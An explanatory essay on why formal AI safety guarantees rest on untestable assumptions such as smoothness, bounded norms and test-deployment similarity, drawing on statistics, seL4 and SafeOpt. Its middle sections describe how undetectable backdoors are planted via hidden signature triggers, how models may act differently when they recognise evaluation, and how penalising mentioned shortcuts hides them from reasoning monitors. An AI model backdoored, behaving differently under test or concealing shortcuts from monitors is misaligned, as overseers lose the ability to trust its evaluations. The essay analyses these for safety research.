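# Untestable Regularity Assumptions Behind Formal AI Safety Guarantees

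## What a formal safety guarantee promises

A formal safety guarantee is a proved statement that an AI system meets a safety condition, usually with a stated probability, if certain assumptions hold. AI safety researchers want such guarantees because a proof can cover situations nobody has tested. The assumptions make this possible. Many of them are regularity assumptions, which require the unknown part of a problem to be well behaved, so that observed cases constrain unobserved ones. The standard example is smoothness, the condition that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Often no feasible test on the available data can confirm such a condition. If it is false, the proof is still correct, but the system may be dangerous.

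### The conditional form

A formal safety guarantee has the form "if A holds, the probability of harm is at most ε". A is the list of assumptions, ε (epsilon) is a small number such as one in a million, and "harm" is an event defined exactly in the theorem, such as a robot arm striking a person during a working day. The proof deduces this limit on the probability of harm from A.

Each part of the guarantee can fail. The proof may contain a mistake, though people can check it line by line, and proof-checking software can do so more reliably. The conclusion may be true but irrelevant if its definition of harm omits the harm people care about. Assumption A may also be false. The theorem would still be true, because it covers only worlds where A holds, but it would put no limit on the actual probability of harm.

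The seL4 microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, is an example from outside AI. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that its binary code does what its specification describes and nothing more. Their *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proof: that the hardware works as their formal model predicts, that about 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct, that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions, which they say are "much more likely to cause problems" than the software that checked the proof.

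### Four kinds of guarantee

Statistical bounds are calculated from a sample, which is a set of situations drawn from a probability distribution. The distribution assigns a probability to each situation a system might meet. Suppose a company draws 3,000 user requests at random and its system handles every one without harm. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be (1 − p)^3000, which is just under 5% for p = 0.001. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. That conclusion holds only if the draws were independent and later requests come from the same distribution, and the second condition is doubtful once users have discovered a new trick. Many statistical bounds concern learned rules. The learner uses the sample to choose among hypotheses, which are candidate rules or candidate accounts of how the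 data arise, and the theorem limits how badly the chosen hypothesis can do.

Other guarantees are proofs relative to a model, meaning a mathematical description of the system and whatever it interacts with. In these proofs ε can be zero, so the bad event never happens in any state the model allows. The seL4 proof is an example, and the guaranteed safe AI research programme would extend the approach to AI systems that act in the world. Whether such a guarantee holds for the real system depends on whether the model leaves out something that matters.

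Results about equilibria come from game theory, where a game is any situation in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge picks the winner, researchers have tried to prove that the answers given in equilibrium are correct. Such a theorem applies to a real system only if the trained debaters end up in the equilibrium it describes, and a game can have several. Driving, for example, has one equilibrium where everyone keeps left and another where everyone keeps right, and a result that holds in one can be false in the other.

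A safety case is a looser form of assurance, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. British regulators introduced the format for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries, including car-making and healthcare, adopted it later. For AI, the basic requirement in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is that developers can explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects the evidence to include experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, the failure of a motivated "red team" to break the safeguards, and facts about the company and the setting. A theorem can be part of this evidence, as in one safety case that rests on debate,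 but the safety case must then also support each of the theorem's assumptions. In 2024 AISI judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time.

### Why the list of assumptions cannot be empty

Suppose a single variable, x, determines a system's situation, and engineers measure no harm at x = 1, 2 or 3. The function f(x) = 0, which means no harm anywhere, fits these results. So does g(x) = (x − 1)²(x − 2)²(x − 3)², which is zero at all three points but equals 36 at x = 4. Multiplying g by a thousand makes the harm at x = 4 a thousand times greater without changing the test results. A fourth test at x = 4 would distinguish f from g, but multiplying g by (x − 4)² gives a function that is zero at all four points and positive at x = 5.

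Drawing a conclusion about x = 4 from the tests requires ruling out g. A limit on the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes, would rule it out. If harm can rise by at most 0.2 for each unit of the dial, then harm at x = 4 is at most 0.2. But the 0.2 limit did not come from the tests, since f and g both pass them.

The no-free-lunch theorem generalises the point to every method of learning from data. According to the theorem, every learning method does exactly as well as guessing on cases it has not seen, when averaged over all the ways the world could be, counting each equally. A method that bets against every pattern in the data does as well, on this average, as one that follows them. This version of the theorem counts predictions as simply right or wrong, and the result may not hold with other ways of scoring. Sterkenburg and Grünwald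 (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds, so there are four possible ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in one. On average it gets half of them wrong, the same as guessing.

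In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert, who proved the original results, considers two scientists who choose among learning algorithms in different ways. He finds no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's. He also gives a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well two lists of numbers align. Each list has an entry for every function that could be the true one. Roughly, the first list gives the probability of each function, and the second gives the weight the algorithm places on it. Choosing a different algorithm changes only the second list.

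Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue convincingly that this sceptical reading goes too far. Counting every possible world equally is itself a drastic assumption. It amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the six bowls already tasted would then carry no information about the other two. The no-free-lunch results still show that no method succeeds everywhere from data alone. Every method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. In many standard methods, the user supplies this bias explicitly as a set of hypotheses, and the theorems about these methods guarantee good performance relative to that set. These guarantees have the same conditional form, with the bias included in A. The no-free-lunch results are therefore compatible with conditional guarantees, but they rule out a guarantee about untested inputs that rests on test results alone.

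### Regularity assumptions and other fine print

A theorem can have several kinds of conditions, and regularity assumptions are easy to overlook among them. Some conditions are definitions, such as the seL4 developers' definition of integrity as the property that data cannot change without permission. Nobody can refute a definition, but it may be the wrong one for the purpose. The developers warn that a proof establishes "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

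Engineering conditions are claims about a particular built system, so engineers know how to check them, even if they don't always do so. An expert can read 340 lines of assembly code. An operator can remove the devices that write directly to memory, or formally verify the software that drives them. The seL4 developers once proved an earlier version of their start-up code correct, and they see no barrier in principle to eliminating every condition on their list that concerns code or low-level hardware management.

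Cryptography depends on mathematical conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved. A typical guarantee assumes that the attacker has limited computing power and that certain functions are hard to reverse. A proof or a counterexample could permanently settle whether those functions are hard to reverse, but no experiment on the encrypted system could.

Reading code or finding a proof cannot settle a regularity assumption, because it concerns how harm varies between the test points, or whether next year's users will resemble this year's. Data may refute it but usually cannot confirm it. The boundary between regularity assumptions and engineering conditions is blurred. Engineers can test whether the hardware works, but a cosmic ray can still flip a bit of memory in a chip that passed every test, and the seL4 developers concede that some assumptions about the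 physical world always remain.

### Proving theorems from imperfect assumptions

The theorems are useful even though their assumptions will rarely be exactly true, partly because a proof replaces a vague worry with a short list of assumptions. To trust seL4, people need to examine a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. The list also guides design, because engineers can sometimes change the system so that an assumption that looked weak now holds, as with the memory-writing devices. Even an assumption known to be false can be useful. The proof that seL4 keeps secrets assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, but the developers know that it leaves out timing, since an attacker can learn things from how long operations take. They therefore keep the theorem, limit its conclusion to the channels in the model, and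 deal with timing by experiment.

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), argues in *Failure might imply existential catastrophe* that where the margin for error is small, perhaps only theorems and similarly rigorous arguments can give the confidence required. The argument depends on the theorem's preconditions describing the real world well, an assumption DragonGod calls non-trivial, which is an understatement. Sceptics reply that for an AI system acting in a complicated environment, any proof may have to rest on premises that do not hold. For instance, a theorem might treat training as a continuous process, while real training proceeds in finite steps and ends up with a different system.

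The more common danger is that nobody looks at the premises at all. Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, from an AI safety company, lists six assumptions that scientists routinely make and that powerful AI may break:

- the quantities in the problem have limits that researchers can estimate;
- researchers can experiment on the thing itself;
- they can safely try again after a failure;
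- the future will resemble an average over what is possible now;
- they can study the system apart from its surroundings;
- it responds to interventions in a straightforward way.

The reasoning on the fourth is that a system strongly optimising for some goal makes improbable states of the world probable, so an average taken today gives them too little weight. Conjecture advises researchers to solve the problem without a limit, find a realistic one, or enforce one. It says that assuming a limit only because the proof needs it, with no plan to do any of these, is "not an argument, just a wish".

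Both sides can cite seL4 in their favour. Its list of assumptions is useful because most entries are engineering conditions that somebody can work to meet. A guarantee for an AI system that rests mainly on regularity assumptions gives its readers much less to act on, and they will be tempted to remember ε and forget A. Safety engineers call a related failure "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues use to mean a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what its writers had already decided. They worry that AI developers are drifting towards it, because safety cases for advanced AI tend to be written around the decision to deploy and to rely on the developer's failure to find problems at that point. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the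 argument. The functions f and g show why a clean test record is weak support by itself.

These questions now affect decisions about training and releasing AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and the company will stop training or withhold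 release if the evidence falls short. Evidence from a test at one stage supports moving to the next only if the system will behave there as it did in the test, which is a regularity assumption even if it is unstated.

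## What makes an assumption untestable, and how it fails silently

An assumption is untestable when no feasible test on the available data can confirm it. Statisticians have defined this idea precisely and proved that some familiar, apparently modest assumptions are untestable.

### The definition

A test of an assumption A, such as "the system will behave in use as it did in testing", is a rule that uses the data to either confirm A or draw no conclusion. The test has level 5% if it wrongly confirms A at most 5% of the time in every possible world where A is false. Its power in a world where A is true is the probability that it confirms A there. A useful test has a low level and high power.

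A is untestable if no test can have more power than its level. In symbols, for every test T and every world v in which A is true,

Pr_v(T confirms A) ≤ sup_w Pr_w(T confirms A),

where w ranges over the worlds in which A is false, and "sup" is the highest of those probabilities or the limit they approach. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, define untestable hypotheses by an inequality of this form. Rolling a twenty-sided die and confirming A on a 20 is a test with level 5% and power 5%. If A is untestable, no sample of any size allows a better one.

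Whether A is untestable depends on what data are available, which worlds count as possible, and how much computing power the tester has. Ruling out some worlds often makes A testable, but doing so is a new assumption.

An untestable assumption differs from an untested one, which somebody could check but nobody has, like code that no expert has read. An untestable assumption may well be true, and it can also be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. For example, "this system never causes harm" is untestable on a finite sample, but one accident would refute it.

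An assumption can be untestable for several reasons. Data may be able to refute it but not confirm it. Rival explanations may predict the same data. The assumption may concern cases that the data never cover. The system may contain the answer even though no efficient test finds it. Testing may also change the behaviour being tested.

### Data that can refute but not confirm

Suppose engineers record a system's response times and want to assume that their distribution has a single peak. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, showed that data can support a lower bound on the number of peaks but not an upper bound. His procedure draws a region around the observed distribution, wide enough to contain the true distribution with 95% probability, and finds the distribution in that region with the fewest peaks. If that distribution has three peaks, the engineers can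 say with 95% confidence that the true distribution has at least three.

A finite sample cannot show that a distribution has at most three peaks, because the distributions consistent with the sample include some with a thousand extra peaks, each too small to affect the sample noticeably. Data can therefore refute the assumption that a distribution has a single peak but never confirm it. Smoothness assumptions have the same problem. Two similar inputs with very different outputs can refute a proposed Lipschitz constant, but no finite set of inputs can confirm one.

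Single-peaked distributions can be distinguished from the rest under a different definition of testing. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) ask for a rule that makes only finitely many mistakes as data accumulate forever. But the person using the rule never learns whether the last mistake has already happened. Someone deciding today whether to release a system needs a known error rate, so level and power are the better standard for safety guarantees.

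### Average harm

Assumptions about average harm are one-sided in the same way. Suppose each use of a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm of size 1,000,000 and otherwise causes none. Its expected harm is 100 per use, but there is about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) that 1,000 independent trials will show no harm, which is the same result a harmless system would give.

A cleverer analysis of the record would not help, as Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved. Their theorem applies to any family of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and every mixture of two members is also a member. Within such a family, a test of the hypothesis that the mean is zero has no more power than its level, whatever the true mean. The proof is short:

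1. Take any distribution P with mean m, and any other number m′.
2. Build a mixture that draws from P with probability 1 − 1/j and from a second distribution, H, with probability 1/j. Choose H to have mean jm′ − (j − 1)m, which gives the mixture a mean of exactly m′.
3. With probability (1 − 1/j)^n, none of the n draws comes from H, and the sample is simply a sample from P.
4. Any test therefore rejects under the mixture at least (1 − 1/j)^n times as often as under P. As j grows, this factor approaches 1.
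5. The highest rejection rate among distributions with mean m′ is therefore at least as high as among those with mean m. Exchanging m and m′ gives the reverse, so the two rates are equal. A test that rejects at most 5% of the time when the mean is zero also rejects at most 5% of the time when the mean is a million.

The example above is this construction with P always equal to zero, m′ = 100 and j = 10,000. Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because for any n there is a larger j.

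The ordinary t-test, which many researchers use to test whether an average is zero, can fail badly here. Suppose a quantity equals 0.0001 except once in 10,000 draws on average, when it equals −0.9999, so its mean is exactly zero. About 90% of the time, all the draws in a sample of 1,000 equal 0.0001. Because such a sample has no variation, the t-test indicates with apparent certainty that the mean is positive.

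*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that if a confidence interval contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the family, it must also contain every other number at least 95% of the time. Because harm cannot be negative, a sample can still show that average harm exceeds some level, but it cannot give the useful upper limit that a safety guarantee needs.

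### Zero failures in n trials

The tester can set an upper limit if something outside the data caps the size of the harm, because the tester then has to limit only how often harm occurs. The earlier calculation for 3,000 clean requests generalises to n independent trials. If the failure rate p is small, the chance that all n trials are clean is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Zero failures in n trials therefore limit the failure rate to about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

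For 1,000 clean trials the limit is 0.3%. If harm is capped at 1,000,000, expected harm is at most 3,000, a correct bound but thirty times the true value. This bound depends on the cap as well as the 0.3% limit, and the cap did not come from the trials.

The 3/n rule requires a great deal of testing when the acceptable failure rate is very small. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the testing time for systems such as aircraft controls, where a typical requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average wait for a single failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces it to 114 years. The paper concludes that it is infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by statistical methods.

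They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For one program, the fitted trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The other is to run several separately written versions together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion hours. But confirming independence at that level takes about as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly, so independence can't be tested when that rate is too low to measure.

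The exception to this conclusion is a system that is used rarely but can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a day in use, and testers can run ten a second, the expected test time for the same requirement is about 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli thought this of little use for the real-time systems they had in mind. It could matter more for an AI system that people consult rarely on important decisions, provided the test inputs resemble the real ones.

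### Rival explanations that predict the same data

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations lead to a complaint about harm. It could be that 1% of conversations are harmful and every victim complains, or that 10% are harmful and one victim in ten complains. Both explanations predict the same stream of complaints, so a test that uses only complaints is equally likely to confirm "at most 1% are harmful" whichever explanation is true. A million more conversations would give a more precise estimate of the harm rate multiplied by the share of victims who complain, but would not separate the two. A different kind of data would, such as an audit of 500 randomly chosen conversations. Attempts to infer people's values from their choices face a similar ambiguity.

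Rival explanations can defeat every test even when their predictions are not quite identical, as Shah and Peters showed for conditional independence. X is conditionally independent of Y given Z if, for someone who already knows Z, learning X gives no further information about Y. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together, but they may be conditionally independent given the temperature. The theorem concerns attempts to refute this assumption. If Z varies continuously, a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, under every conditionally independent distribution, also raises a true alarm at most 5% of the time under every other distribution. The main idea of the proof is to hide one variable inside another:

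1. Suppose sales and drownings really are dependent given the temperature, and some test detects this more than 5% of the time.
2. Cut each temperature off at the sixth decimal place and write the day's sales after it. A temperature of 21.4 degrees on a day with 372 sales becomes 21.400000372. (The actual proof uses binary digits.)
3. Anyone who knows the altered temperature can now read the sales from it. Learning the sales adds nothing, so sales and drownings are conditionally independent given the altered temperature.
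4. Add a little random noise, so that the altered temperature varies continuously but the hidden figure stays readable.
5. The altered data are almost the same as the original data, and hiding the figure further along brings them as close as necessary. The test therefore still raises the alarm more than 5% of the time. But these are false alarms, which contradicts the limit on the test's error.

Some dependent distributions are nevertheless far from every conditionally independent one. Shah and Peters give a case where, for each conditionally independent rival, the probability of some event differs by about 1/24 or more between the two distributions. Enough data would distinguish the dependent distribution from any single rival, but the sales figure can be hidden at any decimal place, and one test has to handle every possible place. Data cannot confirm conditional independence either, because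 very weak dependence changes the sample too little to detect.

The theorem also applies to the claim that an AI system responds to the same situation in the same way in testing and in use. Let Z be a situation described by continuous measurements, X the system's response, and Y whether the situation was a test or real use. The claim is then that X is independent of Y given Z. Without further assumptions, even a large sample from both settings cannot refute this claim at a controlled error rate.

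Testing becomes possible again under further regularity assumptions. If the thermometer records only a few distinct values, the sales figure can't be hidden in the reading, and ordinary independence tests work at each value. For the continuous case, Shah and Peters offer a test that predicts sales and drownings separately from temperature and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid only if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, which is possible if, for example, average sales and average drownings both change smoothly with temperature.

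### Cases the data never reach

The tester in the earlier examples could in principle draw the revealing case, but sometimes this is impossible. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a toy system whose input is a number between 0 and 1. The system gives the right answer, 1, for inputs above a threshold and the wrong answer, 0, for the rest. It counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so if every trial input is above 0.1, no amount of trial data can distinguish the aligned system from the other.

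An assumption about what an AI system would do once it could disable its overseers cannot be tested directly if nobody will risk giving the system that ability in a test. Data from other tests are then evidence about the assumption only if some regularity assumption connects the tested cases to the untested ones.

### Answers that no efficient test finds

Sometimes the tester has all the necessary information but lacks the computing power to use it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on fresh applications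 and finds nothing wrong, because the altered applications almost never occur by chance.

One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered classifier checks whether the insignificant digits of an application contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. If the signatures are hard to forge, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. An auditor who reads the program might still notice the signature check.

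Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction that even full inspection cannot efficiently detect. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple model on top of randomly chosen waves. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who has the model and all its training data still cannot efficiently distinguish the tampered model from a clean one, if a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. That problem is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as conjectured. A similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer relies on the assumption that planted cliques (groups of mutually connected points hidden in a random network) are hard to find.

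An auditor with unlimited computing time could find these backdoors, so "this model has no backdoor" is untestable only if tests must be efficient. The result also depends on how much the attacker controls. A client can block the second construction by supplying the random numbers and verifying the training computation, although this is much harder when the client also relies on the company's expertise.

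*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a further limit on attackers who can influence training only through the labels on the training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the defender must already have examples of the trigger, and the result covers reconstructing a backdoor, not discovering that one exists.

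Even without an attacker, we can also ask whether a neural network with a very surprising property, such as never failing on a vast set of inputs, must have a reason for it in its structure that somebody could check. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the theoretical research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this question into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never send two different inputs to the same output.

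Let C be a reversible circuit that maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits, and suppose no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros. If C behaved like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs would have about a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an output ending in n zeros, and the probability that none did would be roughly e^(−2^n). For n = 10 this is less than 1 in 10^444. So a circuit with this property presumably has it for a reason.

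The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice and meets two conditions. For every circuit C with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept. The advice serves as an explanation of the coincidence, but it can be weaker than a proof because V may accept a few circuits that lack the property. Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

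Running more circuits cannot settle this conjecture, because it is a mathematical statement about all circuits. The Alignment Research Center thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, so nobody could prove it from them. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) states a version for neural networks and takes no position on whether it is true.

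Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, and finding one could be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a worst case in which somebody has scrambled a model's weights so well that no efficient observer can learn more from them than from the model's outputs. ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. According to the same piece, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the problem.

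### Tests that change the behaviour

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only then. Repeating the official test would have kept producing clean results. Researchers had found higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software did not recognise a test. AI models that can recognise when they are being evaluated pose the same problem, because they could behave differently the rest of the time.

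A large sample does not help, because every observation is made during testing and the assumption is about behaviour outside it. Testers can try to disguise the test, but then they have to assume that the disguise works.

### Silent failure

A failure is silent when an assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds, but every measurement still looks normal. The bank's classifier fails silently because its measured accuracy stays high while the company sells loan approvals, and Volkswagen's cars failed silently for years.

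How silently an assumption fails depends on the monitoring's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a given violation. In the example of rare, enormous harm, the chance of missing the violation is 90% over 1,000 trials. Over 100,000 trials it falls to about 1 in 22,000, but by then the expected number of disasters is ten.

A measurement can improve while the problem becomes harder to see. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions 30 of those shortcuts in its written reasoning. Its developers then train it with a penalty for each shortcut it mentions. Afterwards, the model still takes 40 shortcuts but mentions only 10. A monitor that counts mentions would report a fall of two-thirds, although the model's behavior has not improved. Monitoring written reasoning relies on the assumption that a model usually mentions the shortcuts it takes, and this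 training makes it less likely to do so. To notice the problem, the developers would also have to count the unmentioned shortcuts.

### Can anyone certify alignment?

Some researchers argue for a much broader conclusion, that no procedure can certify an AI system as aligned. In his version, Agarwal argues that a certification procedure can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three, when alignment means correct behaviour on every possible input. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

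Half of the argument is about computation. Verifying even simple properties of standard neural networks is NP-hard, so no efficient procedure handles every network unless P = NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure at all can decide every case. These results are sound but concern the worst case. A developer needs to certify only one system and can design it to make the proof easier, as the seL4 team did with its kernel. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and finite precision, fall outside Rice's theorem. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, likewise consider the theorem's results hard to apply to real models.

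The other half of the argument, about information, is weaker. Agarwal argues that an efficient procedure can query only finitely many inputs, and that some misaligned system always matches an aligned one on all of them. This is true for a tester who sees only inputs and outputs, as with the functions f and g. But Agarwal defines the procedure as receiving the system itself, including its parameters, so in the toy example it could read the threshold. Without reading it, the procedure could still query the input 0.05, which settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. Agarwal's lower bound on the number of wrongly rejected systems avoids this problem only by moving the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the queries are fixed.

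Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and calls safe machine learning a logical contradiction. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule, yet teaching a system to be safe would require examples that fully cover every rule. The second premise is wrong, because an inductive bias exists to let a system learn from incomplete examples, and this can succeed when the bias suits the world. Yao's mathematical results also assume that a safe system must cause no catastrophe on any possible input, and that society's tolerance for error falls towards zero as systems become more capable. The results may show that perfect safety is unattainable or impossible to verify in general, but they do not rule out a proof that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting.

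Agarwal's account of what remains possible is more useful than the impossibility claim. Dropping tractability allows exact verification of moderate-sized components, though running times can grow exponentially. Dropping soundness allows statistical statements like those from the 3/n rule. Dropping completeness allows efficient proofs about a restricted set of inputs.

Agarwal tried the last of these on a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. The method, interval bound propagation, computes limits on the output for a whole box of inputs at once. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. The network's accuracy was only 95%, so its output may actually have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the rest of the square. Each successful certificate covers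 infinitely many inputs without testing them one by one, which the argument from finite queries seems to rule out.

Such a certificate is a full formal guarantee, but only for inputs inside the box. Agarwal accepts that ensuring the box contains the inputs the system will receive in use is harder than the verification.

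## Smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs behave alike

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d(x, x′) is the distance between them. If engineers test a system at inputs 0.1 apart, the midpoint between two tests is 0.05 from each. With L = 5, the output there can differ from its neighbours by at most 0.25. With L = 50, it can differ by 2.5. Suppose every test gave an output of zero and harm begins at 1. The first constant proves the system safe between the tests and the second proves nothing, although the test results are the same.

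Closer spacing would help, but the number of points required rises steeply with the number of variables. A grid with spacing 0.1 has 11 points on a line of length 1, and about 26 billion in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

### The RKHS norm

Many guarantees for learning systems use a different measure of smoothness, the RKHS norm. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that a kernel generates.) A kernel k(x, x′) scores how similar two inputs are. With the usual kernels, the score is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Holding one input fixed at x₁ gives a bump-shaped function centred on x₁. Adding up such bumps, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, gives more complicated functions, whose squared norm is

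‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A function that changes quickly has a large norm. For example, suppose a function is the sum of two bumps with equal and opposite weights, and its output must differ by 1 between their centres. If the centres are so far apart that their similarity is almost 0, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 are enough, and the norm is about 0.7. If their similarity is 0.99, the bumps nearly cancel, so the weights have to be 50 and −50, and the norm is about 7.1.

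A limit on the norm therefore limits how fast a function can change, but the norm is harder to interpret than a slope, partly because it depends on the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norm of sin(2πx) under three common kernels as about 4.5, 21 and 65.

### How SafeOpt decides what is safe to try

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, searches for the best setting of a machine while trying only settings it can certify as safe. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune drones, robots and deep brain stimulation. Let f(x) be the machine's performance at setting x, and call x safe if f(x) is at least some limit h. Nobody knows f, but the engineers know at least one safe setting to start from, and each trial gives a noisy measurement. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*,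 describe the procedure:

1. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to perform alike, uses the trials so far to compute an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting.
2. The algorithm forms a band from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where β is a scaling factor. It keeps the tightest limits found so far. Call the lower one ℓ(x).
3. A new setting x′ joins the safe list if some x already on the list satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. If ℓ(x) is 0.9, h is 0.5 and L is 5, every setting within 0.08 of x joins.
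4. The algorithm picks out the safe settings that might be the best, and those whose trial might add new settings to the list. Of these, it tries the one with the widest band.
5. The new measurement updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

The certificates are worth something only if the band contains f. A theorem says that it does, at every setting and after every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ, if β is

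‖f‖ + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

In the second term, R limits the spread of the noise, λ is the noise variance entered into the model, K is the table of similarities between the settings tried so far, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. A user who knows the noise can compute this term. The first term is the norm of the unknown function f, so users have to replace it with a number B and assume that ‖f‖ ≤ B. Further trials narrow the band by reducing σ(x) near the settings tried, but they do not correct B.

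Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that computed β from the formula. Programmers instead set it to 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the guarantee. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3, though they grant that this may produce usefully cautious behaviour.

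### What a wrong norm does

Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on functions they had made themselves, so they knew the right answers. They first examined the band alone. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm 10, and made 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band for β = 2. On average, a function left the band in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the average, so a minority of the functions must account for most of the failures. All the measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1. Far from those inputs, the band runs only from about −2 to 2, but a function with norm 10 can reach 10.

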